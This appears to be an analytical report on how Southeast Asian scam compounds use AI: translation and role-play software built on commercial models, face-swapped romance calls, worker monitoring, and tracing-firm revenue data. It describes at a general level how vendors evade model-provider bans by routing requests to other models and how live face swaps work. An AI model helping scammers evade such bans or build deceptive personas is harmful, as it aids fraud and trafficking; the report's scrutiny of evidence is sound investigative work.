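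Okindo spent four months there, in a room with hundreds of other workers, posing as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made money from cryptocurrency. He targeted American estate agents, and his bosses wanted him to get two of them a day to deposit money. Workers who fell short were beaten and shocked with electric batons. He got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off the compound's electricity.

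Reuters could not confirm every detail of his account, but HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds that year. His story also resembled those of about a dozen other workers Reuters had interviewed. OHCHR describes another case that began similarly. A man freed from KK Park in February 2025 sued the agency that had promised him a customer service job in Thailand, and won in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court.

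Okindo said ChatGPT was the tool that scammers in the compound used most. He relied on it for American expressions and for quick answers about local housing markets. But he did not describe any use of AI in his recruitment. An agency in his own country offered him a job, and he had no particular reason to doubt it.

Other survivors in OHCHR's study describe recruitment that took far more effort than writing an advert. Two men spent three to four months visiting the restaurant where a Vietnamese survivor worked. They claimed to come from his home community, and once he trusted them, they offered him a restaurant job and sold him to a compound. An Indian man had known his recruiter, a friend from his village, for five years. The friend video-called him to show him the office and said the job would let him provide for his disabled father. Another survivor's sister recruited her.

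INTERPOL counts local facilitators like these among the main drivers of the trade. It analysed the notices it issued between 2021 and 2025 for people suspected of trafficking others to scam centres. Most were Red Notices, which ask police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone. About 80 percent of the suspects were men, and 61 percent were between 20 and 39. The figures cover only suspects police had identified, so they probably leave out many relatives, friends and captives who recruited one or two people each.

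Recruiters worked without generative AI for years. In January 2020, police in Montenegro found 84 Taiwanese people whom a group had brought there to phone targets in China and pose as police and prosecutors. North Macedonian police identified 41 potential victims of a similar scheme in May 2021. In both cases, organisers confiscated the workers' travel documents.

It also isn't clear that bad writing was ever much of an obstacle. Of the 19 survivors OHCHR surveyed, 15 had not known that scam compounds existed, and 13 called the promised pay a very important or the most important reason for accepting. Applicants who have never heard of the danger don't search an advert for signs of it. Some people who had been warned didn't apply the warning to themselves. One Chinese woman applying for a passport signed papers about trafficking risks in Myanmar, Cambodia and Thailand without reading them.

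Recruiters do not need to deceive everyone about the job. Le reports that people who apply voluntarily, out of desperation or for the pay, are filling more of the jobs advertised on Telegram. Analysts at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British organisation, see people posting CVs that list the markets they have targeted and the size of the scam teams they have supervised. The crackdown in Cambodia also left thousands of workers stranded without money or papers, and bosses have tried to rehire them because they already know the work.

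AI could also be increasing trafficking by making captives more profitable. If ChatGPT lets a captive hold more conversations, or more convincing ones, the compound earns more from each captive and has a reason to buy more people, whatever the adverts look like. The OSCE and the Bali Process office made this argument about deepfakes in 2024, saying higher profits would drive trafficking in the short term. Neal Jetton, who leads INTERPOL's cybercrime directorate, told Bloomberg he had seen no fall in trafficking so far, though he expects scam centres to need fewer workers eventually.

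### Evidence that would show AI-made adverts trap more people

More applicants do not necessarily mean more captives. Suppose a compound wants 50 new workers a month. If its old adverts brought in 80 suitable applicants and AI-made adverts bring in 160, it still takes 50, but it can be choosier and recruiting is easier. If the old adverts brought in only 30, better ones could mean 20 more captives a month. The effect therefore depends on whether compounds are short of recruits or short of space, which probably varies from place to place.

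There is some sign that operators are short of recruits, because they offer captives rewards for bringing in new ones. They would have little reason to do this if a free flier attracted as many applicants as they wanted. The Poipet users discussed recruitment incentives in the same set of accounts that produced the adverts, so AI had apparently not made paying for recruits unnecessary. If AI-made adverts start to work very well, these payments should fall, and survivors could report whether they have.

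Tracing particular adverts would be more direct. OpenAI has the images that the Poipet users generated. Social media companies could look for posted copies and count the replies. Aid groups that help people return home could ask them to identify the advert they answered. Even a few matches would establish that particular people answered AI-made adverts and ended up captive, which nobody has yet shown publicly. The matches would not establish that those people would have ignored ordinary adverts.

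Ngeth has collected 4,991 scam job adverts posted in Telegram channels between 2023 and 2026, as generative AI tools spread. Comparing the adverts over time could show whether they became more fluent or began to appear in new languages, but not who answered them. If more of the channels' users now know what they are applying for, the adverts may have changed for that reason rather than because of AI.

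A better test would compare language groups, because models became good at some languages well before others. If AI-written adverts and messages trap more people, recruitment should have risen most in communities whose language recruiters couldn't write until models could, and less where they could always use English or Chinese. Agencies that assist returning workers could compare the two groups year by year. They would have to allow for wars, changes in visa rules, and new government rescue efforts, which can sharply increase the number of identified victims even if recruitment hasn't changed.

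A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could show job seekers genuine adverts, old fraudulent adverts and versions of those fraudulent adverts rewritten by an AI model, and ask which they would apply for. If people rejected the old frauds but accepted the rewritten ones, that would be quantitative evidence for Baroud's point about lost warning signs. The experiment could not measure how many people would go on to board a plane, and its results would not apply to workers recruited by someone they knew and trusted.

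Aid workers could ask each returning worker whether the advert still exists. Operators often take the worker's phone, but a partner or friend who forwarded the post may still have it on their own phone.

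## AI software sold to scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines

Traffickers brought Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam compound in Myanmar, where he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He had to make each target fall in love within four days, and supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. He told the Associated Press for *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using dozens of profiles. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

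Most of the 50,000 people could have received little more than an opening message. If Koorimannil kept 100 conversations going, and each lasted the four days his bosses allowed, he would have talked to about 750 people in a month, or 1.5 percent of the total. The rest looks like the mass messaging that compounds already used for first contact. The range of countries is harder to explain without software. His targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a dairy farmer in Georgia, and he gave his interview in Malayalam, a south Indian language.

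Duncan Okindo, the Kenyan held in KK Park, used ChatGPT as his main AI tool. Koorimannil used software that a vendor had built on American companies' AI models, so the scammers using it did not deal directly with the model providers.

### How the investigators identified the software

The Associated Press (AP) investigated scam centres with the makers of FRONTLINE's US public television documentary *Scammed* (2026). AP's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation* lists as sources tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos from scam centres, and interviews with 58 scam targets and three dozen current and former scammers. The reporters also analysed 202,013 internet connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar to work out which companies carried the compounds' traffic. The connection records came from commercial advertising data obtained by International Justice Mission,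 an anti-trafficking charity. They cover only devices that share their location, and AP had to remove some fraudulent advertising traffic. The data can show that a device was in KK Park at a certain hour, but not what its user was typing.

The evidence about AI comes mainly from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies conflict and security. For *Deceptive by Design*, its analyst Di Girolamo (2026) worked with AP and began with accounts from scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines of the tools they used. He then examined the vendors' websites, domain registrations, company registers and Telegram channels, along with a 2024 advert seeking a freelance engineer to build one of the programs. He also downloaded two of the programs and read the code that runs on the user's own computer, but he could not access the code on the vendors' servers.

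The interviews are good evidence that scammers used these tools, but they don't show how many compounds used them or how much of a worker's daily work involved them.

| Program | What it offered a scam team | How C4ADS identified the AI models | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translated chats on 14 platforms and suggested replies in character | Read the user-side code and asked the chatbot | Whether the chatbot's answer was true, and who owns KT |
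| SCRM Champion | Put 15 platforms on one screen, suggested replies, passed targets between workers | Read the vendor's public list of the APIs it used | Which models it called, because the vendor had encrypted the code |
| CloudSeven | Took screenshots of workers' desktops and reported on their behaviour | Found more than 20 models and model services in the code | Which model, if any, the monitoring part used |

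### Translation and role-play

KT Smart Translation combined Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. For example, an Ethiopian worker posing as an engineer could use it to exchange messages with a widow in Poland, each writing and reading in their own language. If she asked a technical question about his work, he could turn to a role-play chatbot loaded with notes on engineering, which would suggest an answer. The bot keeps those notes, so the persona stays consistent from day to day. A supervisor who reads only Chinese could later translate the whole conversation.

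Google Translate, DeepL and Papago were all available by 2017, so KT's translator mainly saved workers from copying messages back and forth, which matters a lot to someone with 100 conversations open. The role-play bot added a newer capability, since no translation app could invent a plausible answer about a job the worker had never done.

Di Girolamo reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 powered the role-play bot, based on downloading a trial version and asking the bot what it was. That is weak evidence. Chatbots are unreliable about their own identity, partly because other developers' models have learned from text that ChatGPT wrote, and a vendor can instruct a cheaper model to give a more impressive name. GPT-4 is a reasonable guess, but the evidence that SCRM Champion used OpenAI's models is stronger, because the vendor's own documentation listed the connection.

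SCRM Champion resembles ordinary customer-management software for sales teams. Its AI assistant drafted replies and suggested follow-ups. In the 2024 advert, the vendor asked for a system that would let users check whether a colleague had already talked to a target and export their contacts for others to review. The vendor also wanted reverse translation, which probably meant translating a message back into the original language to check it before sending. Because the advert is a specification, it is better evidence of what the vendor wanted than of what the finished program did. However, the company later advertised automatic transfers of customers between users.

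In a scam, a transfer would let a low-paid worker handle first contact and then pass promising targets to a colleague who is better at extracting money. The colleague would continue the conversation as Ella.

### The wider pool of possible workers

Di Girolamo concludes that scam operators can now recruit workers regardless of their language skills. His source is the Bali Process office's announcement of its 2024 brief, so he is repeating the office's forecast without testing it. "Regardless" also seems too strong, because survivors told the OSCE that a captive's resale price still depended on which languages the captive spoke.

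He found better evidence in his own research, though he gives it less emphasis. KT offered its menus in more than a dozen languages, including Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo (spoken mainly in Ethiopia) and Mizo (from the part of north-east India that borders Myanmar). Only the person using the software reads the menus, so these are the workers' languages rather than the targets'. KT marketed itself to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, few of which need sales staff who read Oromo. But Ethiopia, India and Sri Lanka were among the most common home countries of the compound workers IOM helped.

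The menus suggest that KT expected customers to employ people who read neither Chinese nor English comfortably. The menus don't show whether compounds started taking such workers because the software made them useful, or whether KT added Oromo because Oromo speakers already in the compounds were struggling to use the software.

All four built-in chatbots answered in Chinese by default, even when asked a question in another language. Perhaps Chinese-speaking staff used the role-play bot and everyone else mostly used the translator. If so, the software gave the least help to the least educated workers, who had the most to gain from expert advice.

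### Monitoring the workers

CloudSeven let an employer watch employees' screens remotely, take random screenshots, log working hours and receive AI-generated reports on each person's behavior. Many lawful employers buy similar software, but a worker in a compound who gets a bad report can't resign and may be beaten.

It is unclear how much AI was used to monitor workers. The summary of *Deceptive by Design* says CloudSeven's 20-odd models produced the reports on employees, but the body of the report says a separate program handled the monitoring, and Di Girolamo could not determine which models, if any, it used. The list of models he found may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can download ready-made components that already include connections to dozens of models. The code shows that CloudSeven could call these models, but not that any customer used them on a worker.

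SCRM Champion also advertised performance reports with "sentiment analysis" that tracked emotional changes in a target's replies. A manager could use this to see which workers' targets were gaining or losing interest. Di Girolamo infers that overseers might check quotas this way, which is plausible, but he cites no manager or worker who described it.

The translated chat logs are probably the more important form of surveillance, although they are the least sophisticated. Before, a compound where Ethiopians wrote to Poles needed a supervisor who could read their messages. With KT, a Chinese-speaking supervisor can read all of them, so captives can no longer quietly warn a target or let one go, which was one of their few ways to resist. Di Girolamo cites reports of workers being tortured for refusing to target certain people.

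Compounds punished workers severely with or without such software. BTA's *Global Scams Technology*, a set of AP photographs, includes one of Ebisa, an Ethiopian engineer, after a beating at the Deko Park compound in Myanmar that left him blind in one eye. Neither AP nor Di Girolamo links a particular punishment to a software-generated report. To look for such a link, aid workers could ask survivors whether managers ever showed them a score or read a translated chat back to them.

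### Whether the vendors knew who was buying

SCRM Champion and CloudSeven belonged to 007TG, a suite of 13 products that scammers in the Philippines used. Other products managed social media accounts in bulk or disguised the user's location. Both 007TG and KT presented themselves as helping Chinese entrepreneurs sell overseas, and the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation* acknowledges that the software also has legitimate uses.

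Di Girolamo suspects that the developers deliberately designed the software for scammers. KT claimed to be a Singaporean company, but he could not find it in Singapore's register. Its websites carried testimonials with photographs apparently taken from LinkedIn, attached to different names on different sites. He also notes that KT accepted payment through Tron, a cryptocurrency network that carried more than half of the world's illegal crypto activity in 2024. This evidence is less convincing, because most transactions on Tron could still be lawful.

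Di Girolamo concludes from shared domain registrations that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a Singapore marketing company that had a 2024 memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud's marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven, and an ordinary exporter might well have bought SCRM Champion there without wondering who else used it. C4ADS stresses that naming a company does not imply that it broke any law, and AP found no evidence that the American technology companies it investigated had done anything illegal.

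A customer list would settle much of this, but it may no longer exist. In December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had compromised its servers and that it was closing. HiSeven began taking down its websites the same month. Di Girolamo thinks 007TG could have closed because of the attack, police pressure or something else. The company closed as trading stopped on Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace with strong links to the scam industry.

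The hacking story is at least plausible, and a competitor may have been responsible. Chinese authorities had recently seized the website of a similar product, Haiwang SCRM, and published chat logs from it. According to Di Girolamo, the logs confirm that the people behind Haiwang had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the service offline.

This may not have inconvenienced the compounds. By December 12, another software company had published a guide to help 007TG's stranded customers choose a safer alternative. Di Girolamo does not report that KT closed.

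### Why a ban by one model provider achieves less

When Okindo typed a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI could read it and close the account. If a worker uses resold software instead, the AI provider deals with the vendor and receives short requests to translate a sentence or suggest a reply. Many of these would look the same if they came from a hotel's booking desk. If the vendor also has lawful customers, their requests may come through the same account.

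If the model provider discovers the misuse and closes the vendor's account, the vendor can change a setting to send requests to another company's model. The worker in Myanmar clicks the same button and may not notice the switch.

CloudSeven's code made this kind of switch easy. It used a wrapper for each model's API that sent requests in the format the model expected and returned answers in a format CloudSeven could use. Customers could choose specific versions of models including Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, as well as downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma, which a vendor can run without any provider. SCRM Champion got similar flexibility from Dify, a platform for building applications with language models. KT didn't need this flexibility for translation because it used four services and would still have had three if it lost one.

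Di Girolamo found that vendors could switch models, but found no case of one doing so after a ban. The replacement may be worse at Georgian or refuse requests that the old model accepted, and the vendor has to open and pay for a new account. A ban probably hurts most when one model is much better than the rest at something scammers need, and least for everyday translation, which many models now do well.

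OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings, but this may have been a small setback for whoever was using them. Bans should work better if providers warn one another, so that a vendor who loses one account soon loses those with other providers, or if, as C4ADS proposes, they check who customers are before granting API access.

### Whether AI raises takings

At AP's request, the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs examined scammers who had bought the two sets of tools and found that they had taken in tens of millions of dollars. Cryptocurrency networks publicly record every transfer between addresses, and firms like TRM try to establish who controls each address. The findings show that at least some buyers were running profitable scams, but they don't establish whether other buyers were lawful customers.

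It doesn't establish that the software earned them the money. AP gives no figure for similar scammers who didn't buy the tools, or for the same scammers before they did. Tens of millions is also small beside the $17 billion that Chainalysis, a rival tracing firm, estimates scammers took in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025. (TRM could only trace payments in cryptocurrency that it could tie to these vendors, so the true total is probably higher.)

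TRM also publishes an index of AI adoption among criminals who use cryptocurrency. It rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, according to Faridi (2026), in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime*. Because the index measures use, a higher score doesn't show that AI has made criminals more money.

The most direct comparison is in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), which Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence gave to a US Senate committee in January. It compares scams that had made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese vendors of face-swap software, deepfakes and language models with scams that had no visible link of this kind.

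| | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Burns Koven reads the extra transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more targets at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes the bigger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first explanation better. Takings and transfers per day are both about nine times higher, which implies that the typical payment was about the same size in both groups, at around $135. This estimate is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average. Better persuasion could still explain some of the gap if it brought in more people who paid similar amounts.

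The whole gap in takings between scam operations that buy AI software and those that don't could also exist if the software had no effect. Large operations have more money and staff, which could make them more likely to buy it.

| | Large operations, taking $3 million each | Small operations, taking $200,000 each | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an AI vendor | 15 | 5 | $2.3 million |
| Don't pay one | 5 | 75 | $375,000 |

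The buyers take about six times as much on average, a bigger gap than the 4.5 times Chainalysis found, although the software is worthless.

The same testimony gives good reason to think that something like this is happening. Burns Koven reports that scams using phishing kits, which are packages for building fake websites, are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Professionals probably buy supplies while amateurs mostly don't, so any purchase is a sign of a professional operation. It is implausible that a bundle of fake accounts alone multiplies a scammer's income by 238. If the figures measured the effect of the purchases themselves, fake accounts would be worth about fifty times as much to a scammer as AI.

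A measurement problem also skews the comparison in the same direction. An operation that receives 35 payments a day leaves more traces than one that receives four, so Chainalysis has more chances to identify its addresses and notice a payment to an AI vendor.

If AI does raise scams' takings, another bias, in the opposite direction, would make the difference look smaller than it is. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, so the comparison group must contain many AI users. Workers like Okindo would probably put their compound in that group if they paid by card or used a free account. I can't see a way to tell from the published figures which bias is larger, and Chainalysis couldn't either without more data on the comparison group.

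AI could also make scams more profitable by cutting operating costs, even if revenue doesn't rise. INTERPOL officials told Bloomberg that AI lets operators scale up cheaply, which makes them more willing to risk being caught. Neither tracing firm has published an estimate of those savings.

Chainalysis could do a better test with records it probably already has. Transfers are dated, so it could find each operation's first payment to an AI vendor, compare revenue before and after, and check the change against operations of similar size that bought later or never. If large operations simply buy more tools, their revenue should have been high before the purchase and changed little afterward. A rise soon after the purchase would be much better evidence that AI increased revenue, though an operation that was already expanding might buy software as part of the expansion.

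The closure of 007TG offers another test. Its customers lost their software within weeks of one another and, if the company's account of the hack is true, for reasons unrelated to how well their scams were going. TRM has already identified some of the buyers, so it could check whether their takings fell in December 2025 and how quickly they recovered. A short dip should be detectable, since a drop in romance-baiting takings during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday is visible in data from Burns Koven's testimony. However, Tudou Guarantee stopped trading at about the same time, and losing a place to buy services might have reduced scammers' takings whatever software they used.

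## Face-swapped video calls in romance scams

The Chainalysis comparison grouped sellers of face-swap software with sellers of language models, so it can't show what face-swapping alone is worth to a scammer. In romance-baiting scams, face-swapping mainly lets the scammer agree when the target asks for a video call.

For years, asking for a video call was good protection against romance scams. A scammer using a model's stolen photographs could not appear on video as her, and many gave themselves away with excuses such as a broken camera or a strict employer. A group could get round this by employing a woman to appear on camera and using her photographs from the start, but she could take only one call at a time.

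### How a live face swap works

A face-swapped video call still requires someone to sit in front of a camera and talk. In each frame, the software finds that person's face and works out its angle and expression. It then generates the persona's face with the same angle and expression and blends it into the picture. The calling app receives the altered video as if it came from an ordinary camera. Keeping up with 30 frames a second limits how much detail the software can get right. Another program can change the person's voice.

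Face-swapping software usually leaves the performer's body, hands and room unchanged. Errors in the swapped face are most likely when something passes in front of it or the performer turns sharply to one side. On a phone with a weak connection, a blurred cheek looks like bad reception.

A widower who has been writing to an attractive stranger for three weeks can compare the face on a video call only with photographs the scammers sent him. This makes him easier to fool than someone who knows the person being imitated. A two-minute call seems to confirm that the woman exists and is the person writing to him, and the performer can then blame the connection and hang up before many flaws appear in the face swap. Deepfakes can also fool people who know the person being imitated. The British engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with deepfakes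 of its chief financial officer and other managers.

Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that she is real, and that 90 percent of real partners would agree to a call. The table shows the chance that she is real after he asks, depending on how many scammers can manage a convincing call. All the percentages are invented.

| | 5% of scammers can manage a call | 50% of scammers can manage a call |
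|---|---|---|
| She appears on a call | 95% | 64% |
| She refuses | 10% | 17% |

Face swapping removes most of the reassurance that a successful video call used to give. Refusing a call is still a strong warning sign, so asking for one remains worthwhile, as long as the target doesn't treat a successful call as proof of identity.

### The Hung Hom ring

The best-documented case is a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. They raided an industrial unit in Hung Hom, arrested 27 people and put the losses at more than HK$360 million (about US$46 million), according to RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024). The ring targeted men in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore and India.

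The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) reports that the Hong Kong group was the first local one of its kind that police had caught. Members with backgrounds in the triads, Hong Kong's organised crime groups, ran it. They set up the centre in October 2023 and recruited some staff with offers of clerical work, and some of those recruits stayed for the money after learning what the job was. The deception resembles recruitment into scam compounds, but the police account doesn't mention guards or captives.

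The 21 men and six women were between 21 and 34 and mostly well educated. CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* describes separate departments for different stages of the scam. First contact was usually a text from someone posing as an attractive woman who had added the wrong number. Staff then followed a training manual, parts of which police later posted on Facebook. Staff were instructed to learn how the target saw the world and build a persona to suit him, invent a failed relationship or business to deepen his trust, and then describe a future together, including trips, to lead him towards investing.

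Digital media graduates from local universities did the technical work, and the ring built its fake cryptocurrency platform with fraudsters and IT specialists overseas. A board ranked teams and workers. Police said the leader in the last month had "gained" US$266,000, but did not make clear whether this was money taken from targets or the worker's own share. If it was money taken, it is roughly consistent with the total losses of US$46 million over a year, which average about $142,000 a month for each of the 27 people arrested, although some, such as the technicians, would have brought in nothing directly.

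The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reports that, according to police, the ring sent targets AI-generated photographs early on and used AI to change workers' faces and voices when targets asked for video calls. Police did not say that AI wrote any of the messages. People built trust over weeks of conversation, using methods that would have worked just as well with stolen photographs.

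The clearest benefit of the face-swapping software was probably in staffing. Most of the scammers were men pretending to be women, and the software let the man who had written the messages take the video call himself. He already knew the character's story, including what he had written about her divorce. Otherwise, the ring would have needed its six women, or others hired for the purpose, to take the calls, and their faces would have had to match the photographs.

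Iu Wing-kan, a police superintendent, said the altered faces and voices made targets trust the scammers unquestioningly. That may be true of the men who paid, but anyone who became suspicious and stopped replying would have lost nothing and had little reason to contact the police, so investigators would mostly have met people the calls had fooled.

The police seized more than 100 phones. If the conversations on them survive, investigators could check whether deposits began or grew soon after a video call. Comparing men who had a call with men who didn't would be less reliable, because the men who asked for one may have been more suspicious than the rest, or more in love, and either would affect how much they paid.

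### The Kowloon Bay ring and the courts

Reporting on the Hung Hom ring mostly ends with the arrests, so what is known about it is the police's version, which the defendants have had little chance to answer publicly. The ring is easy to confuse with a similar Hong Kong case that has gone further in court.

Around the start of January 2025, police raided two sites in neighbouring industrial buildings in Kowloon Bay and arrested 31 people (RTHK, *31 arrested over investment 'scams'*, 2025). This ring, too, had run for more than a year with members in their twenties and early thirties. One was a Hong Kong Premier League footballer who chatted with targets in what sources called a "frontline" role (The Standard, *Deepfake dating crypto ring dismantled*).

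Prosecutors first charged five people, including the alleged mastermind, then nine more in early 2026. All 14 face a charge of conspiracy to defraud, and four also face charges of handling the proceeds. The Witness, a Hong Kong news site, reported that the alleged laundering came to about HK$9.7 million. The magistrate adjourned the case to April 29 so that prosecutors could prepare its transfer to the District Court, which can impose longer sentences. Eleven defendants got bail and three stayed in custody. At that point, 17 of the people arrested had not been charged.

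By comparison, the Kowloon Bay ring used the same kind of technology and had about as many staff, but made far less money.

| | Hung Hom | Kowloon Bay |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested | 27 | 31 |
| Time in operation | About a year | More than a year |
| Reported losses | Over HK$360 million | Over HK$34 million |
| Losses per person arrested | About HK$13 million | About HK$1.1 million |

(The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam* describes the HK$34 million as recovered, but RTHK gives it as the amount lost.)

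Skill, contacts and the wealth of the people each ring happened to reach probably mattered more than face-swapping software. If the software decided how much a ring could take, the gap between the rings' takings should be smaller. The rings may have differed in how often they used it, since Kowloon Bay's workers held deepfake calls only in some cases. Police may also have traced fewer of the Kowloon Bay ring's targets, most of whom lived abroad. Overseas groups controlled that ring's fake investment sites and paid it 40 to 50 percent of the takings, so the workers on camera were one part of a larger business.

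### The people in front of the camera

Insiders have described brief face-swapped calls as routine. The technology has not fully replaced labour, because for now a live swap needs at least one person per call. That person has to hold a conversation in a language the target understands, remember weeks of messages and react naturally to jokes.

Text translation software doesn't help much on video calls. A captive who reads only Amharic can use it to write to a widow in Poland, but on a call she would notice that he doesn't speak Polish. Live speech translation could eventually solve this, though a delay before every reply would be awkward in a call between supposed lovers. Until then, a compound that targets many countries has reason to keep a few people who speak the victims' languages well for calls and have everyone else type. This would help explain why compounds still pay more for captives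 who speak foreign languages.

Hong Kong's rings trained their existing staff. The Kowloon Bay ring, for example, taught both male and female recruits to pose as attractive, financially independent women. Other groups may be hiring people specifically to appear on video calls. Le saw a Telegram advert for a night-shift modelling job in Pakistan, which may be an example because its hours would suit calls to the Americas. This is a guess about one advert, which could also have been bait for another kind of exploitation.

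If the job was real, the offer of $4,000 a month implies that software did not let just any captive do the work. A face swap changes what the performer looks like, but it can't make a frightened or exhausted person charming. If generated characters start to hold convincing conversations without a human performer, such adverts should become rarer or the pay should fall. Researchers who already collect scam job adverts from Telegram could track both.

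### Where the 600 percent figure comes from

UNODC's October 2024 threat analysis found that mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups had risen by more than 600 percent on the online platforms it monitored in the first half of that year. Reports on scams in South-East Asia often cite this as a 600 percent rise in deepfakes. A chart caption in what appears to be a Reuters story, reposted by Reuben Abati (2024), describes the measure more specifically as a count of deepfake keywords in selected underground Telegram marketplaces and forums between February and August 2024.

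UNODC was therefore measuring talk in places where criminals buy and sell services. It did not count frauds, calls, targets or money.

Other publications misdescribed what had risen. JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025) describes a surge in AI-generated deepfake content tied to fraud, which suggests that the number of fake videos rose by hundreds of percent. Cybersecurity Asia describes a rise in deepfake advertisements on messaging platforms such as Telegram. This is closer to what was counted, since many of the mentions were presumably adverts, but a buyer's question or a complaint about a bad product would also contain the keyword.

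A 600 percent rise means seven times as many mentions, but UNODC's press release doesn't give the starting number. If the monitored channels had 20 mentions in February and 140 in July, one seller posting four times a day could account for the whole increase. A sevenfold rise from 20,000 would mean something very different about the market.

The same UNODC research identified more than ten providers selling deepfake software on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in the region, a more modest finding but probably a more useful one. It establishes that there is a market with several competing sellers, who would not stay long without customers. It does not show how many of those customers were running romance scams or how often they used the software. According to Koroleva, UNODC's 2026 assessment again documents criminals using deepfakes.

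### Why official counts are so low

Hong Kong's official figures suggest no surge in deepfake video scams. In June 2024 the security chief, Chris Tang, told legislators that the city had seen three since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. One involved a group that used face swapping to apply for loans totalling HK$200,000 under stolen identities. The legislator whose question prompted the official reply, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, had cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in such scams in the first quarter of 2024.

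Tang's June count was too low. It could not have included the Hung Hom ring, which had been operating for about eight months by then, because police received intelligence about the ring only around August.

More recently, a government paper for legislators, Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), reported that no deepfake-related scams were recorded from January to May 2026. Police recorded 11,565 technology crimes in those months, with losses of HK$2.07 billion. The zero does not show that scammers in Hong Kong had stopped face swapping because, like the FBI's count of AI-related complaints, it leaves out people who never realised that AI was involved. Police would count their reports among the 2,817 cases of "miscellaneous fraud", the category that includes online investment scams. In addition, many people who lose money to rings in Hong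 Kong live elsewhere and complain to their own police.

Officers who raid a scam centre can see the software on its computers, so the zero suggests that they dismantled no ring like Hung Hom's in those five months.

### How well people and software recognise a face swap

Most people can't reliably recognise a deepfake by looking. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people judged correctly about 55.5 percent of the time overall and about 57 percent for video. The margin of error for both figures included 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

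Participants in deepfake detection studies had an advantage over scam targets because researchers had asked them to look for fakes, whereas a scam target hopes the caller is real. But the target can talk to the caller, and an unexpected request, such as asking the caller to turn their head or pass a hand across their face, could expose a fault that a recorded clip would never reveal. The studies didn't measure how much this helps, and it will help less as the software improves.

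Detection software does better in the laboratory than outside it. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues collected deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video, and ran existing detectors on them. On a standard measure of how well a program separates real from fake, the openly available video detectors scored about 50 percent lower than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Scores probably dropped because a detector learns the faults of the fakes in its training data, and newer fakes have different faults. Both face swaps and detectors have changed since 2024, and a live call is a different problem from a clip that an analyst can replay.

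Even a good face-swap detector could give mostly false warnings if a calling app ran it on every call. Suppose one video call in 1,000 uses a swapped face, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of real calls. In 100,000 calls, it would flag 90 fake calls and 4,995 real ones, so about 98 percent of its warnings would be wrong and users would soon ignore them.

The same program would be much more useful if it checked only calls between people who met online a few weeks ago and have started to discuss investments. If one in four of those calls were fake, 100 calls would produce about 22 correct warnings and four false ones. But an app would need to know what the two people had been writing about, and the company can't read messages on an encrypted service. The widower does know that a woman he has never met has started talking about a trading site, which is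 a better reason for suspicion than anything he could see in her face.

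## Whether language models can replace scam workers

Compound workers spend most of their time typing messages to victims over weeks, while a face-swapped call lasts a few minutes. A language model could in principle send those messages without a human operator. If it did so as well as a captive does, syndicates would have less reason to buy captives.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked inside the industry. They also ran a week-long trial in which volunteers chatted with a person and an LLM, believing both were people, and tested whether content filters, programs that check messages for harmful content, detected romance-baiting conversations. They conclude that these scams could be fully automated, but none of the three parts supports that claim alone.

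### What insiders said about the work

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample is large for such a secretive business but not random.

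The team worked out the roles in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from floor plans that survivors drew and staffing figures that personnel staff confirmed. About 87 percent of the staff did first contact and trust-building, and the rest handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical work.

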